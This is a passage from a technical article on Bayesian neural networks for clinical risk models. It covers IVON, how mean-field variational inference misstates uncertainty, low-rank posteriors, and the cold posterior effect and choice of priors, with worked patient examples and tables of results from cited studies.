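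IVON estimates the curvature by multiplying each gradient by $(w-\mu)/\sigma^2$. For the patient in the training step above, this gives $-1.52 \times 0.12/0.01 = -18$, although the average curvature for that patient is about 0.6. Single estimates are nearly useless and may even have the wrong sign, so IVON averages them over about 20,000 steps or more and adds a correction that keeps $h$ positive. It also divides each update of the mean by $h + \delta$, so weights move further where the loss is flat.

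Shen and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a network with 272,000 weights:

| Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Expected calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.9% | 0.288 | 4.0 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1% | 0.289 | 5.3 |
| Laplace, last layer only | 91.5% | 0.284 | 3.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.9% | 0.242 | 0.8 |
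| IVON | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.8 |
| Deep ensemble of five networks | 93.6% | 0.198 | 1.4 |

Most of IVON's gain in calibration came from averaging its predictions over 64 draws of the weights. When it used only the mean of each weight, its calibration error was 3.4 points. Training with IVON took as long as ordinary training on this network and about 20% longer on language models with 125 and 355 million weights. An earlier version won a 2021 competition that scored methods by how closely their predictions matched those of a reference posterior, which had taken hundreds of specialised processors to compute. But the winning entry combined several IVON runs, so it was not a single mean-field approximation.

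Later comparisons are less favourable. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) tested seven approximations on three image datasets and found that Bayes by Backprop and IVON were consistently the weakest. Part of the disagreement may come from tuning. Cheng and colleagues searched over learning rates and batch sizes, but not over the starting value of $h$. In Shen and colleagues' tests, accuracy was 92.7% when that value was 0.5, 86.7% at 0.01, and 9.9%, no better than guessing, at 0.001.

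*Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that IVON diverged in 14 of 20 runs when training an 83-weight network on 200 data points, even with settings chosen by an exhaustive search. A hospital modelling a rare complication may have about that much data, so this failure is probably more relevant to it than IVON's success on large language models.

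## Errors in uncertainty caused by the mean-field approximation

An optimiser such as IVON can at best find the mean-field distribution closest to the posterior. Even that distribution may approximate the posterior badly because it leaves out correlations between weights, and patient records often determine combinations of weights much better than individual weights.

### Why the weight variances come out too small

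A risk model might include two blood tests, urea and creatinine, which both rise when the kidneys fail. In most training patients, the two are either both high or both low, so the data show clearly how risk changes when both rise but give little information about how much each contributes. If the coefficient for urea is larger than estimated, the one for creatinine must be smaller to fit the same outcomes. Suppose the exact posterior is normal, with a variance of 1 for each coefficient and a correlation of −0.9 between them.

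The mean-field approximation replaces this posterior with two independent normal distributions, and training (by raising the ELBO) minimises the KL divergence from the approximation $q$ to the posterior. If $\Sigma$ is the posterior covariance matrix and $s_i^2$ is the variance that $q$ gives to weight $i$, the part of the divergence that depends on the variances is

$$\tfrac12\sum_i\Big(s_i^2\,(\Sigma^{-1})_{ii}-\ln s_i^2\Big), \qquad\text{which is smallest when}\qquad s_i^2=\frac{1}{(\Sigma^{-1})_{ii}}.$$

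The mean-field variance of weight $i$ is the variance it would have if all the other weights were known exactly. In the example, this is $1-0.9^2 = 0.19$ for each coefficient, while the true marginal variance is 1.

This KL divergence is an average over draws from $q$, so it is large when $q$ puts probability where the posterior has almost none. The posterior is a long, narrow ridge, with a variance of 1.9 along it and 0.1 across it. A $q$ with a variance of 1 for each coefficient would be a round cloud that extends past both sides of the ridge, into regions where both coefficients are too high or both too low. Its KL divergence from the posterior is 3.4 nats, compared with 0.83 for the smaller cloud. Averaging over draws from the posterior instead would favour the variance of 1, but if those draws were available, the approximation would be unnecessary.

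Margossian and Saul (2023) proved in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* that independent normal distributions always underestimate the variance of the weights in a correlated normal posterior. These distributions also underestimate the posterior's entropy, a measure of overall spread, though not necessarily to the same degree. Shrinking the two variances in the example lowers the entropy by 1.66 nats, while removing the correlation raises it by 0.83. In large problems the two effects can nearly cancel, so the entropy per weight is almost right even though every variance is too small by a constant factor.

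### The same error in two patients

A clinician sees the uncertainty in a patient's logit, not in the weights. Patient C has urea and creatinine one standard deviation above average. Patient D has urea one standard deviation above average and creatinine one below, as might happen in a frail person with a bleeding stomach ulcer, because bleeding raises urea and low muscle mass lowers creatinine. The variance of the logit is $1 + 1 + 2(-0.9) = 0.2$ for C and $1 + 1 - 2(-0.9) = 3.8$ for D. The mean-field approximation ignores the correlation and gives $0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38$ for both. The table also gives the 95% intervals, assuming both patients have a central logit of −2.4 (a risk of 8.3%).

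| Patient | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Ratio | Exact 95% interval | Mean-field 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, both tests raised | 0.20 | 0.38 | 1.9 | 3.6% to 18% | 2.6% to 23% |
| D, discordant tests | 3.8 | 0.38 | 0.1 | 0.2% to 81% | 2.6% to 23% |

The mean-field approximation gives intervals that are somewhat too wide for common patients and far too narrow for unusual ones. A clinician would see identical intervals and could not tell from them that the records contain almost no information about patient D.

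Choosing different variances does not help. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul's *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) argues that an independent approximation cannot simultaneously match a correlated posterior's variances, entropy and marginal precisions (the quantities $(\Sigma^{-1})_{ii}$ above). Matching the precisions gives each coefficient a variance of 0.19, matching the entropy gives 0.44, and matching the variances gives 1. Patients C and D would then both have a logit variance of 0.38, 0.87 or 2.0, respectively. None of these is right for either patient, and independent coefficients always give the two patients the same logit variance.

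### Too much uncertainty about ordinary patients

The mean-field approximation is usually described as making a model overconfident, but it can make predictions either overconfident or underconfident, as Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*. They studied linear regression with normal noise of known variance and independent, identical normal priors on the coefficients. In this setting the exact posterior has a formula, and the best mean-field approximation has the same mean, so the two differ only in covariance.

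Odgers and colleagues find that the ratio of mean-field to exact variance always averages exactly 1 across the posterior's principal directions, as the ratios 1.9 and 0.1 do in the example. They say that they have no intuitive explanation for this, but it means that if the approximation is too confident in many directions, it must be far too uncertain in a few.

Because every coefficient has the same prior variance, the mean-field variance is never smaller than the exact one in the direction in which the training patients vary most. The main theorem extends this from one direction to the average training patient. Let the prior variance be $1/\alpha$, the noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the number of training patients $N$, and let $S$ be the mean-field covariance matrix. Averaged over the training patients,

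$$\text{mean-field variance} - \text{exact variance} = \frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{N}\big(\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma - \mathrm{Tr}\,S\big),$$

where the traces are the sums of the weights' variances under the exact posterior and the approximation. The mean-field variances are smaller, so the right-hand side is never negative. The more the approximation shrinks the variances of the weights, the more it inflates the uncertainty about patients like those in the training data.

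The kidney example satisfies the theorem if each coefficient has a prior variance of 4 and the two tests have a correlation of about 0.95 in the training data. The average training patient then has an exact variance of 0.30 and a mean-field variance of 0.38. The excess is modest because there are only two coefficients, but it grows with the number of tests that all move together. If each coefficient has a prior variance of 1 and the data reduce the exact variance along the shared direction to 0.01, the mean-field variance in that direction is 0.02 with two tests, 0.17 with 20 and 0.91 with 1,024. With 1,024 tests, the mean-field approximation therefore misses most of the reduction in uncertainty that the data provide.

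That calculation follows a proof by Odgers and colleagues, which holds the exact variance fixed as the number of tests grows. If each extra test is standardised and so adds information of its own, the mean-field variance does not return to the prior variance, but it still exceeds the exact variance. For example, when the data alone would reduce the variance of a single test's coefficient from 1 to 1/11, the mean-field variance with twenty matching tests is 18 times the exact variance.

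The experiments agree with the theory. Odgers and colleagues fitted a wavy curve with 16 and then 1,024 overlapping bell-shaped functions. The exact posterior gave nearly the same intervals both times, while the mean-field intervals were about right with 16 functions and far too wide with 1,024. They repeated the comparison on public regression datasets, holding out the data at one end of a chosen variable's range as unfamiliar cases. The temperature at which the approximation best matched the exact posterior was below 1 for familiar cases, meaning that its variances were too large, and often above 1 for unfamiliar ones.

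For neural networks, they offer only what they call preliminary evidence. Two networks trained with IVON on the same simple data both fitted it reasonably well, but the one with 512 units per layer had much wider intervals than the one with 16. They had no exact posterior for comparison. A risk model also doesn't fit the theory's assumptions, because its outcome is yes or no and its posterior is only approximately normal. But risk models probably share the problem, since the two-patient example depends on correlated weights and not on the type of outcome.

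### Patients between two well-studied groups

Fitting a linear model to two large groups of patients also constrains its prediction for a patient halfway between them, but a neural network's risk curve can bend there. Suppose a hospital's training records come mainly from a maternity ward, with patients around 30, and a geriatric ward, with patients around 80. The network could fit both groups and still predict almost any risk at 55, so the exact posterior should be wide for a 55-year-old.

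*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2020) compares inference methods on two clusters of points in two dimensions, using a network with one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network gave almost indistinguishable results, with much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them. Mean-field variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout were as confident between the clusters as at the data.

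They also proved that no better optimiser or prior could repair this. Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and any independent normal distribution over its weights. Consider two patients who differ only in age, one younger than average and one older, and a third on the line between them who is closer to the average age than either. The theorem states that

$$\mathrm{Var}\,f(\text{middle}) \le \mathrm{Var}\,f(\text{young}) + \mathrm{Var}\,f(\text{old}).$$

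The same bound applies to any line through the point where every variable is at its average. If the logit's standard deviation is 0.2 for a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old, it can be at most 0.28 for a 55-year-old on the line between them. With a central risk estimate of 8.3%, the 95% interval can be no wider than about 5% to 14%, even if the hospital has never treated anyone of that age. The limit is tighter for Monte Carlo dropout that leaves the inputs intact, because the variance at the middle point cannot exceed the larger of the variances at the two ends.

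The reason is easiest to see if the input weights are fixed and only the output weights $v_j$ and the bias $b$ are random. Because they are independent, the variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}\,f(x) = \sum_j \mathrm{Var}(v_j)\,\phi(a_j)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(b).$$

Each $\phi(a_j)^2$ is zero on one side of a boundary and rises like a parabola on the other, so a sum of these curves can have a valley between two groups but never a hump. Correlated output weights would add negative terms to the sum, which could cancel the uncertainty at 30 and 80 and leave it at 55. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe the same effect in terms of the fit. For the fitted function to vary in the middle while staying close to the data on both sides, a change in one weight must come with compensating changes in others.

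That paper also contains a test that a hospital could copy. The researchers sorted each dataset by one variable, trained on the lowest and highest thirds, and tested on the middle third. On two of the datasets, an ordinary network's log-likelihood was dozens or hundreds of nats worse than that of a linearised Laplace approximation with full correlations, and the mean-field network did about as badly as the ordinary one. On the usual random splits, however, the mean-field network was among the best methods. A random split of the data on 30- and 80-year-olds would falsely reassure the hospital in the same way, because it would not test the network on the ages in between.

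The misplaced uncertainty also matters when a model selects which cases to investigate next. Foong, Burt and colleagues started with five records from a 14-variable dataset on ship engines and added 50 more, always choosing the one with the most uncertain prediction. With the infinite-width Gaussian process, the error was 0.04, compared with 0.12 for random selection. With a mean-field network with one hidden layer, it was 0.94, compared with 0.15 for random selection. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1. The network repeatedly selected extreme records and missed the clusters nearest the centre. A hospital that used such a network to decide whose charts to review might keep selecting its oldest and youngest patients.

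### Whether depth removes the problem

The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer. Foong, Burt and colleagues also proved that a mean-field network with two hidden layers can produce any continuous pattern of means and variances if it is wide enough. In their proof, one unit in the last hidden layer outputs the desired mean, and another outputs the desired standard deviation, which is multiplied by a random output weight with mean 0 and variance 1.

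Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argue in *Liberty or Depth* that deep networks do not need correlated weights. Independent weights in successive layers multiply together, and the products are correlated because they share factors. In the kidney example, suppose one hidden unit computes urea minus creatinine and another computes urea plus creatinine, with almost certain input weights and no nonlinearity. Suppose also that the output weights are independent, with variances of 0.95 and 0.05 respectively. Patient C has a difference of 0 and a sum of 2, so the logit's variance is $4 \times 0.05 = 0.2$. Patient D has a difference of 2 and a sum of 0, so the variance is $4 \times 0.95 = 3.8$. Both variances are exactly right, although all the weights are independent.

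Farquhar and colleagues prove that a linear mean-field network with three or more layers of weights can produce correlations between any pair of coefficients in the linear function it computes. They extend part of this result to networks with activations that are never exactly zero. They also prove that a sufficiently wide mean-field network with two hidden layers can approximate the whole distribution of predictions, not just its mean and variance.

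Training may not find such solutions. The four input weights in the kidney example must be nearly certain, and with an N(0,1) prior and a standard deviation of 0.01, each adds 4.6 nats to the KL term. A cruder solution may therefore have a higher ELBO. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and Foong, Burt and colleagues observed it in networks with up to four hidden layers. The mean-field standard deviation was often ten times too small between the two clusters and somewhat too large at them. Odgers and colleagues later predicted a similar pattern from linear regression. Adding layers did not help. Even when training started from weights that gave the right uncertainty, maximising the ELBO removed it.

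Farquhar and colleagues reply that these experiments were small, with at most 16 input variables and 55 training points, and that the theorem weakens quickly as variables are added. In ten dimensions, it allows a patient surrounded by training cases to have up to 1,024 times the average variance of those cases. They also point out that the theorem concerns logits, not classification decisions. That objection is weaker for clinical risk, because a patient's risk distribution is the distribution of the logit after the sigmoid.

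One study's evidence on the mean-field approximation is mixed. The study sampled the posteriors of networks with about 1,000 weights and found that ignoring correlations between weights did much less harm in deep networks than in shallow ones. But the samples from the deepest ReLU networks were less reliable, with accuracy falling from 99.7% at two hidden layers to 74.6% at ten. On a large image benchmark, independent and correlated approximations were about equally accurate. But in two networks, including correlations cut the expected calibration error by about half, from 4.6 to 2.0 points and from 5.7 to 2.8. In a third comparison, between different training methods, the independent version had the lower error, at 2.9 points against 8.0.

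On a one-dimensional example with two separated groups of data, a mean-field network with three hidden layers was more uncertain in the gap than a network with one, though still less uncertain than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Farquhar and colleagues got this result after searching over temperatures from 0.1 to 100 and choosing 65, so it does not show what standard training would do. A deeper network can give the 55-year-old a suitably wide interval, but depth does not ensure one. Neither side tested networks on hospital records, which tend to have more variables than the small experiments and far fewer cases than the image benchmark.

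### Very wide networks

Width can cause the opposite error. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that as the layers of a fully connected network grow wider, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation converge to the prior's predictions. This holds for any depth and any fixed dataset. In the same limit, the exact posterior instead becomes a Gaussian process fitted to the data.

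For one hidden layer of $M$ units, with N(0,1) priors and an output divided by $\sqrt M$, the average logit is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}[v_j]\;\mathbb{E}[\phi(a_j)].$$

The mean-field approximation treats the weights as independent, so the average of each product $v_j\phi(a_j)$ is the product of the two averages. For an odd activation function such as tanh, where $\phi(-a) = -\phi(a)$, a unit's average output is zero if its input weights are centred on zero. For the product to have a nonzero average, the means of both the input and output weights must therefore move away from zero, which raises the KL term. The data limit how large the KL term can be, however wide the network is, so the sum of the products' averages stays bounded while $\sqrt M$ keeps growing. Under an exact posterior, $v_j$ and $\phi(a_j)$ can be correlated, so their product can have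 a nonzero average even if each of them averages zero.

The proof has several conditions:

- The activation function must be odd, apart from a constant offset, and must not change too steeply. This covers tanh and the sigmoid but not ReLU.
- Full convergence requires an outcome with normal noise of constant variance. For yes/no outcomes, Coker and colleagues proved only that the mean and variance of the logit converge.
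- The number of patients stays fixed. If it grows as well, the guarantee for one hidden layer requires the width to grow faster than the square of the number of patients.

The guarantee is therefore weak at ordinary network widths. For one hidden layer of $M$ units and a typical patient, the average logit is within about $0.94\,\mathrm{KL}/\sqrt M$ of its prior value. If the KL term were 540 nats, equal to the gain in the earlier example with 10,000 patients, the network would need about 26 million units for the bound to keep the logit within 0.1 of its prior value. Convergence was much faster in practice, at least on tiny datasets. With two observations, whose outcomes were −1 and +1, the average prediction was within about 0.01 of the prior once the network had more than 1,000 units.

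ReLU networks do not have to revert to the prior, because a ReLU's average output is positive and varies from patient to patient even under the prior. Coker and colleagues constructed a dataset that a very wide ReLU network still fit, but on another dataset its predictions closely resembled the prior. On the real and synthetic datasets they tried, wider networks tended to fit worse with either activation function. This is consistent with Dusenberry and colleagues' automatic search, which chose a recurrent layer of 16 units for the fully Bayesian network. Recurrent layers typically use tanh, although the theorem covers only fully connected networks.

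In the limit, the model would give the 55-year-old a suitably wide risk distribution, but it would also give wide distributions to the 30- and 80-year-olds, even though the hospital has ample data about them. The output bias would still adjust to the overall event rate, so all three would have roughly the same central risk. An evaluation that checked uncertainty only for unusual patients would miss this problem.

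*Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2021), an earlier version of the work, notes that a network with fixed random input weights avoids the problem, because adding units then adds no penalty for those weights. SNGP's output layer has fixed random input weights. It also keeps the correlations between its output weights, which matter for uncertainty in the gap between groups. Foong, Li and colleagues found that an ordinary hidden layer followed by an output layer with full correlations was enough to produce extra uncertainty between clusters.

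### Low-rank posteriors

Full correlations for all the weights of a large network would need too much memory, but a small number of shared factors can produce many of them. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, write each weight matrix $W$, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, as a product

$$W = AB^{\top}, \qquad W_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{r} A_{ik}B_{jk},$$

where $A$ has size $m \times r$, $B$ has size $n \times r$, and the rank $r$ is small. The entries of $A$ and $B$ have independent normal distributions, and training proceeds as in Bayes by Backprop. Two weights in the same row share the factors $A_{i1},\dots,A_{ir}$, so in general they are correlated. This resembles Farquhar and colleagues' argument, because the product amounts to two linear layers with a narrow layer between them.

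A matrix that connects 44 inputs to 128 hidden units has 5,632 weights, and the mean-field approximation stores 11,264 numbers for it. With $r = 15$, the low-rank version stores 5,160. Limiting the rank to $r$ also rules out every weight matrix of higher rank, however well it fits the data. Toure and Stephens bound the resulting loss by the size of the parts of the best-fitting matrix that a rank-$r$ matrix must omit, so the method suits networks whose weight matrices are already close to low rank.

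Toure and Stephens tested it on predicting death in intensive care from MIMIC-III. The networks had two hidden layers of 128 units and used 44 vital signs and laboratory values from the first 48 hours. There were 40,406 training records and 4,490 test records, with a death rate of 8.4%. The unfamiliar group was 5,357 newborns, 1.1% of whom died. Toure and Stephens measured how well model uncertainty separated the newborns from the test patients, using mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged risk minus the average entropy of the individual risks. The table gives averages over five runs.

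| Model | AUROC for death | Negative log-likelihood | AUROC for detecting newborns | Stored parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.922 | 0.284 | 0.500 | 22,400 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.929 | 0.300 | 0.738 | 112,000 |
| Mean-field | 0.895 | 0.401 | 0.770 | 44,800 |
| Low-rank, $r = 15$ | 0.895 | 0.433 | 0.802 | 13,600 |

The low-rank network was the best at detecting newborns and used the least memory, but its lead over the mean-field network was small relative to the standard deviation of the mean-field score across runs (0.051). The deep ensemble predicted deaths better, with a log-likelihood loss of 0.300 compared with 0.433, and the single ordinary network had the lowest loss.

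All of these losses are poor in absolute terms. Giving every patient a risk of 8.4% would yield a loss of about 0.29, and only the ordinary network did better, by a small margin. Networks that rank patients this well should have much lower losses, so their risks must be badly calibrated. The risks also seem to be too high. Toure and Stephens scored how well each model's uncertainty identified its own mistakes. The ordinary network has no model uncertainty, so its score of 0.145 is simply its error rate. Predicting survival for everyone would give an error rate of only 8.4%, so the network must have given risks above 50% to more survivors than non-survivors. Training that gave extra weight to the rare deaths could explain this. Recalibration might change how the methods rank on log-likelihood.

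Newborns are also an easy test of unfamiliarity, because a check of the patient's age would identify them all. They lie far outside the adult data, so the results provide little evidence about a 55-year-old between two groups of adults. A forecasting experiment in the same paper gives stronger evidence for correlated weights. Toure and Stephens trained networks on air pollution in Beijing and used data from Guangzhou as the unfamiliar group. The mean-field network detected the Guangzhou data no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.492, while the low-rank network scored 0.710 and the deep ensemble 0.730. On Beijing data, however, the ensemble's intervals contained only 31% of the measured values, compared with 79% for both the mean-field and low-rank networks.

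Toure and Stephens suggest combining the approaches in an ensemble of low-rank networks. In a supplementary experiment on classifying film reviews, an ensemble of five was substantially better calibrated than one low-rank network and better at separating familiar from unfamiliar text. But such an ensemble would lose much of the memory saving, since on the mortality task five low-rank networks would need about 68,000 parameters, three times as many as the ordinary network.

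## Posterior temperature and how much the choice of prior matters

The mean-field approximation tends to give ordinary patients too much uncertainty. A modeller can reduce it by sharpening the whole posterior with a single number, the posterior temperature $T$:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big[p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}.$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary posterior. A temperature below 1 gives a narrower, "cold" posterior, and one above 1 gives a wider, "warm" posterior. Multiplying the KL term by $T$ instead raises only the likelihood to the power $1/T$. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, calls the result a tempered posterior.

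To illustrate the difference, suppose the records alone give a coefficient an estimate of 1 with a variance of 1, and its prior is N(0,1).

| Posterior | Mean | Variance | Odds ratio at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| Cold, $T = 0.5$ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| Likelihood alone tempered, $T = 0.5$ | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.9 |

Cooling narrows the posterior around the same mean, while tempering the likelihood also moves the mean towards the data. With a normal prior, cooling to $T = 0.5$ has the same effect as tempering the likelihood to the same temperature and halving the prior variance.

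The difference between tempering only the likelihood and cooling the whole posterior matters most where there are no data. For the drug that the training hospital never prescribed, tempering the likelihood leaves the weights at their prior width. Cooling the posterior to $T = 0.1$ divides their standard deviation by about 3. If the output weights stay the same size, the 95% interval for the patient on that drug shrinks from 2–27% to about 6–12%, without any new data on the drug.

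### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) drew attention to cooling in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, which showed how much it improved predictions. They called this the cold posterior effect. They used a sampling method that follows noisy gradients, not variational inference, and tested one network on the CIFAR-10 photographs and another on film reviews. At $T = 1$, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single ordinary network. On the photographs, accuracy and log loss improved markedly once $T$ fell below 0.1, and the advantage persisted down to 0.0001. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

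The result is surprising because Bayes' rule should give the best predictions on average if the prior and likelihood are right. Wenzel and colleagues checked this on small networks, using data generated by a network drawn from the prior, and found that $T = 1$ was best with both their sampler and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The real tasks therefore had to differ from the assumptions in some way.

The size of the correction is also hard to defend. A temperature of 0.0001 is equivalent to counting every training example 10,000 times. In the lactate model with 10,000 patients, it would cut the coefficient's standard deviation from 0.039 to 0.0004, leaving almost no model uncertainty.

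Many researchers had already been cooling their posteriors. Wenzel and colleagues listed four earlier sampling papers that used temperatures below 1, two of them originally by accident. Papers on variational inference had used KL weights from 1/2 down to 1/100,000. The effect has since appeared outside classification. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, *Priors Matter* (2025) compares five temperatures on a set of simple video games, with 50 runs each, and finds a clear link between lower temperature and better play. This is odd because such a program relies on its uncertainty to decide what to try next.

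### A poor prior

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior was the reason their networks predicted better at temperatures below 1. When they drew networks from an N(0,1) prior on every weight, each network assigned most photographs to just a few classes. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect, and larger networks needed lower temperatures.

Fortuin and colleagues therefore looked for a better-shaped prior. Their histograms had shown that the weights of ordinary fully connected networks had heavy tails, which a Laplace distribution matched far better than a Gaussian. They then used heavy-tailed priors in Bayesian versions of such networks, again with a sampling method. Prediction error and log loss fell in nearly every comparison. The best temperature with these priors was about 1, so the cold posterior effect disappeared or even reversed.

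In image networks, priors that correlate neighbouring weights improved predictions, but mostly at low temperatures, so the cold posterior effect grew. Heavy-tailed priors reduced the effect but gave worse predictions. A poor prior can explain the effect in fully connected networks, but Fortuin and colleagues leave its cause in larger image networks open.

In their fully connected networks, cooling made it harder to recognise images from an unfamiliar dataset, even where it improved predictions on familiar ones. A hospital that chose its temperature by predictive performance could therefore end up with a model that is worse at flagging unfamiliar patients. The experiments also included nine public regression datasets, which are more like patient records than photographs are. $T = 1$ gave the lowest error on all nine, and Gaussian, Laplace and Student-t priors performed about equally well.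 These regression results are weak evidence about clinical risk, because independent runs of the sampler disagreed and the outcomes were continuous quantities rather than events.

Castillo and Egels (2024) give some theoretical support for heavy-tailed priors in *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights*. They proved that, with suitable scaling, the posterior approaches the true function at nearly the best possible rate as data accumulate, even if the modeller does not know in advance how smooth that function is. The result also covers mean-field approximations. Their main theorems use a likelihood raised to a power below 1, which gives the data less weight and widens the posterior, whereas cooling sharpens it. Statisticians also call this a tempered posterior, so "tempered" can describe either a sharpened or a widened posterior.

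### Curated labels

Aitchison attributes the cold posterior effect mainly to the likelihood. The makers of standard image datasets leave out ambiguous images, often by keeping only those on which several labellers agree. If one labeller would call an image a cat with probability 0.8, three independent labellers would all do so with probability $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$. The correct likelihood for an image that passed this test is therefore the usual one cubed, which is equivalent to tempering the likelihood with $T = 1/3$. The match is only approximate because standard training ignores the discarded images, which also carry information.

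Aitchison tested the idea on galaxy images, each labelled by about 50 people. One dataset contained 12,500 galaxies chosen at random, and the other contained the 12,500 on which the labellers agreed most. As the temperature fell, the error rate and log loss changed by a factor of about 3 on the high-agreement set and by only about 20% on the random one. In a second test, on photographs, the cold posterior effect was strong when training used one label per picture and almost vanished when it used all 50 or so. Deliberately adding wrong labels weakened the effect and eventually reversed it.

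In-hospital deaths are recorded, not decided by consensus, so this argument gives no reason to cool the posterior of a mortality model. It might justify some cooling for a model trained on chest X-rays if the researchers dropped every image on which the radiologists disagreed.

### Data augmentation

Image researchers usually train on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each picture, a practice called data augmentation. The likelihood doesn't fully account for the variety these copies add, so the posterior at $T = 1$ may be too wide.

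In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on modern networks using 512 specialised processors. The computation for the photographs was equivalent to more than 60 million ordinary passes through the data. Without data augmentation, the Bayesian networks at $T = 1$ beat both a single ordinary network and an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks. When Izmailov's group reran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, the cold posterior effect disappeared. Fortuin and colleagues also found that it almost vanished without augmentation.

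*How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) argues that tempering the likelihood is enough to correct the error that data augmentation introduces. But in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021), Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues built models that handle augmentation with a valid likelihood and still found the cold posterior effect.

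Augmentation also cannot explain the cold posterior effect on the film reviews, for which Wenzel and colleagues used none. On the same data and the same type of network, Izmailov's group found that $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and log loss of the temperatures they tried. The two experiments used different samplers and different prior variances (1 in Wenzel's, 1/40 in Izmailov's), so either difference could explain the disagreement. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that the conditions that produce the effect have been hard to identify.

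Even Izmailov's group found that cooling made predictions considerably more robust on photographs with added noise. It probably works by shrinking the weights that the training data leave undetermined, which also removes the wide distribution that would have shown that a picture was unfamiliar.

### Four priors, seven methods and three datasets

Sampling methods come close to the true posterior, but few hospitals could supply the computing power they need. In November 2026, Cheng and colleagues studied which choices matter with methods that need less computation. They combined Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors with seven methods and temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. They ran each combination three times on three standard image collections (handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs), without augmentation, and compared it with an ordinary network on accuracy, log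 loss, calibration error and a version of the Brier score.

Three of the methods, Bayes by Backprop, IVON and the linearised Laplace approximation, fit a normal distribution to the weights. The other four train a group of networks together and add a force that keeps them from settling on the same solution. The force acts on the weights in two of these methods and on the predictions in the other two.

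| Method | Benefit from cooling | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop and IVON | Large | Weakest, even at their best temperatures |
| Laplace approximation | Varied with the dataset and measure | Good log loss, poor calibration error |
| Groups kept apart in weights | Little | Strong, often matching or beating the ordinary network |
| Groups kept apart in predictions | Slight | Strong |

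For a given method and dataset, the accuracy curves for the four priors largely overlapped at every temperature, even though the priors have very different tails. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the method first, then tuning the temperature, and only then working on the prior family.

This is consistent with the results of Fortuin and colleagues, whose heavy-tailed priors helped when they used sampling. The prior also made little difference when they repeated their photograph experiment with mean-field variational inference. They suggest that the approximation is too restrictive for the prior to have much influence. Izmailov's group also found that mean-field inference approximated the posterior poorly. Its top prediction matched that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 88.8% of test photographs, compared with 91.5% for a deep ensemble. When a study finds little sensitivity to the prior,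 the result may therefore reflect its approximation more than Bayesian networks in general.

The November 2026 study also leaves open several ways a prior could matter. Cheng and colleagues kept each prior's scale fixed, although scale alone can decide whether the prior risks are extreme or moderate. They chose training settings by accuracy on validation images, which may favour accurate classification over good uncertainty estimates, and they attribute spikes in the Laplace approximation's log loss and calibration error to this choice. They tried no temperature above 1, so the study could not show whether widening the posterior would help. They also did not measure how well the networks recognised unfamiliar images, the task on which the family of priors mattered most in the influenza experiment.

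None of the data were clinical. A prior has the least influence with datasets like these image collections, which have tens of thousands of examples and no rare classes, and far more when events are as rare as in the study of hydramnios.

### One temperature for two kinds of patient

Cheng and colleagues suggest that cooling helps normal approximations because it corrects errors in their variances. In the linear case, the size of that correction follows from a short calculation. A normal posterior with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ has a density proportional to

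$$\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12 (w-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(w-\mu)\Big).$$

Raising a Gaussian posterior with covariance $\Sigma$ to the power $1/T$ divides the exponent by $T$, which multiplies $\Sigma$ by $T$ and leaves the mean unchanged. Odgers and colleagues proved that in linear regression, the best mean-field approximation also keeps its mean and has all its variances multiplied by $T$. The variance of every patient's logit is therefore multiplied by $T$ as well.

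The mean-field variance was 0.38 for both patient C, whose kidney tests agreed, and patient D, whose kidney tests disagreed. The exact variances were 0.20 for C and 3.8 for D.

| Temperature | Mean-field variance for both | Error for C | Error for D | 95% interval shown for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 1.9 times too large | 10 times too small | 2.6% to 23% |
| 0.53 | 0.20 | None | 19 times too small | 3.6% to 18% |
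| 10 | 3.8 | 19 times too large | None | 0.2% to 81% |

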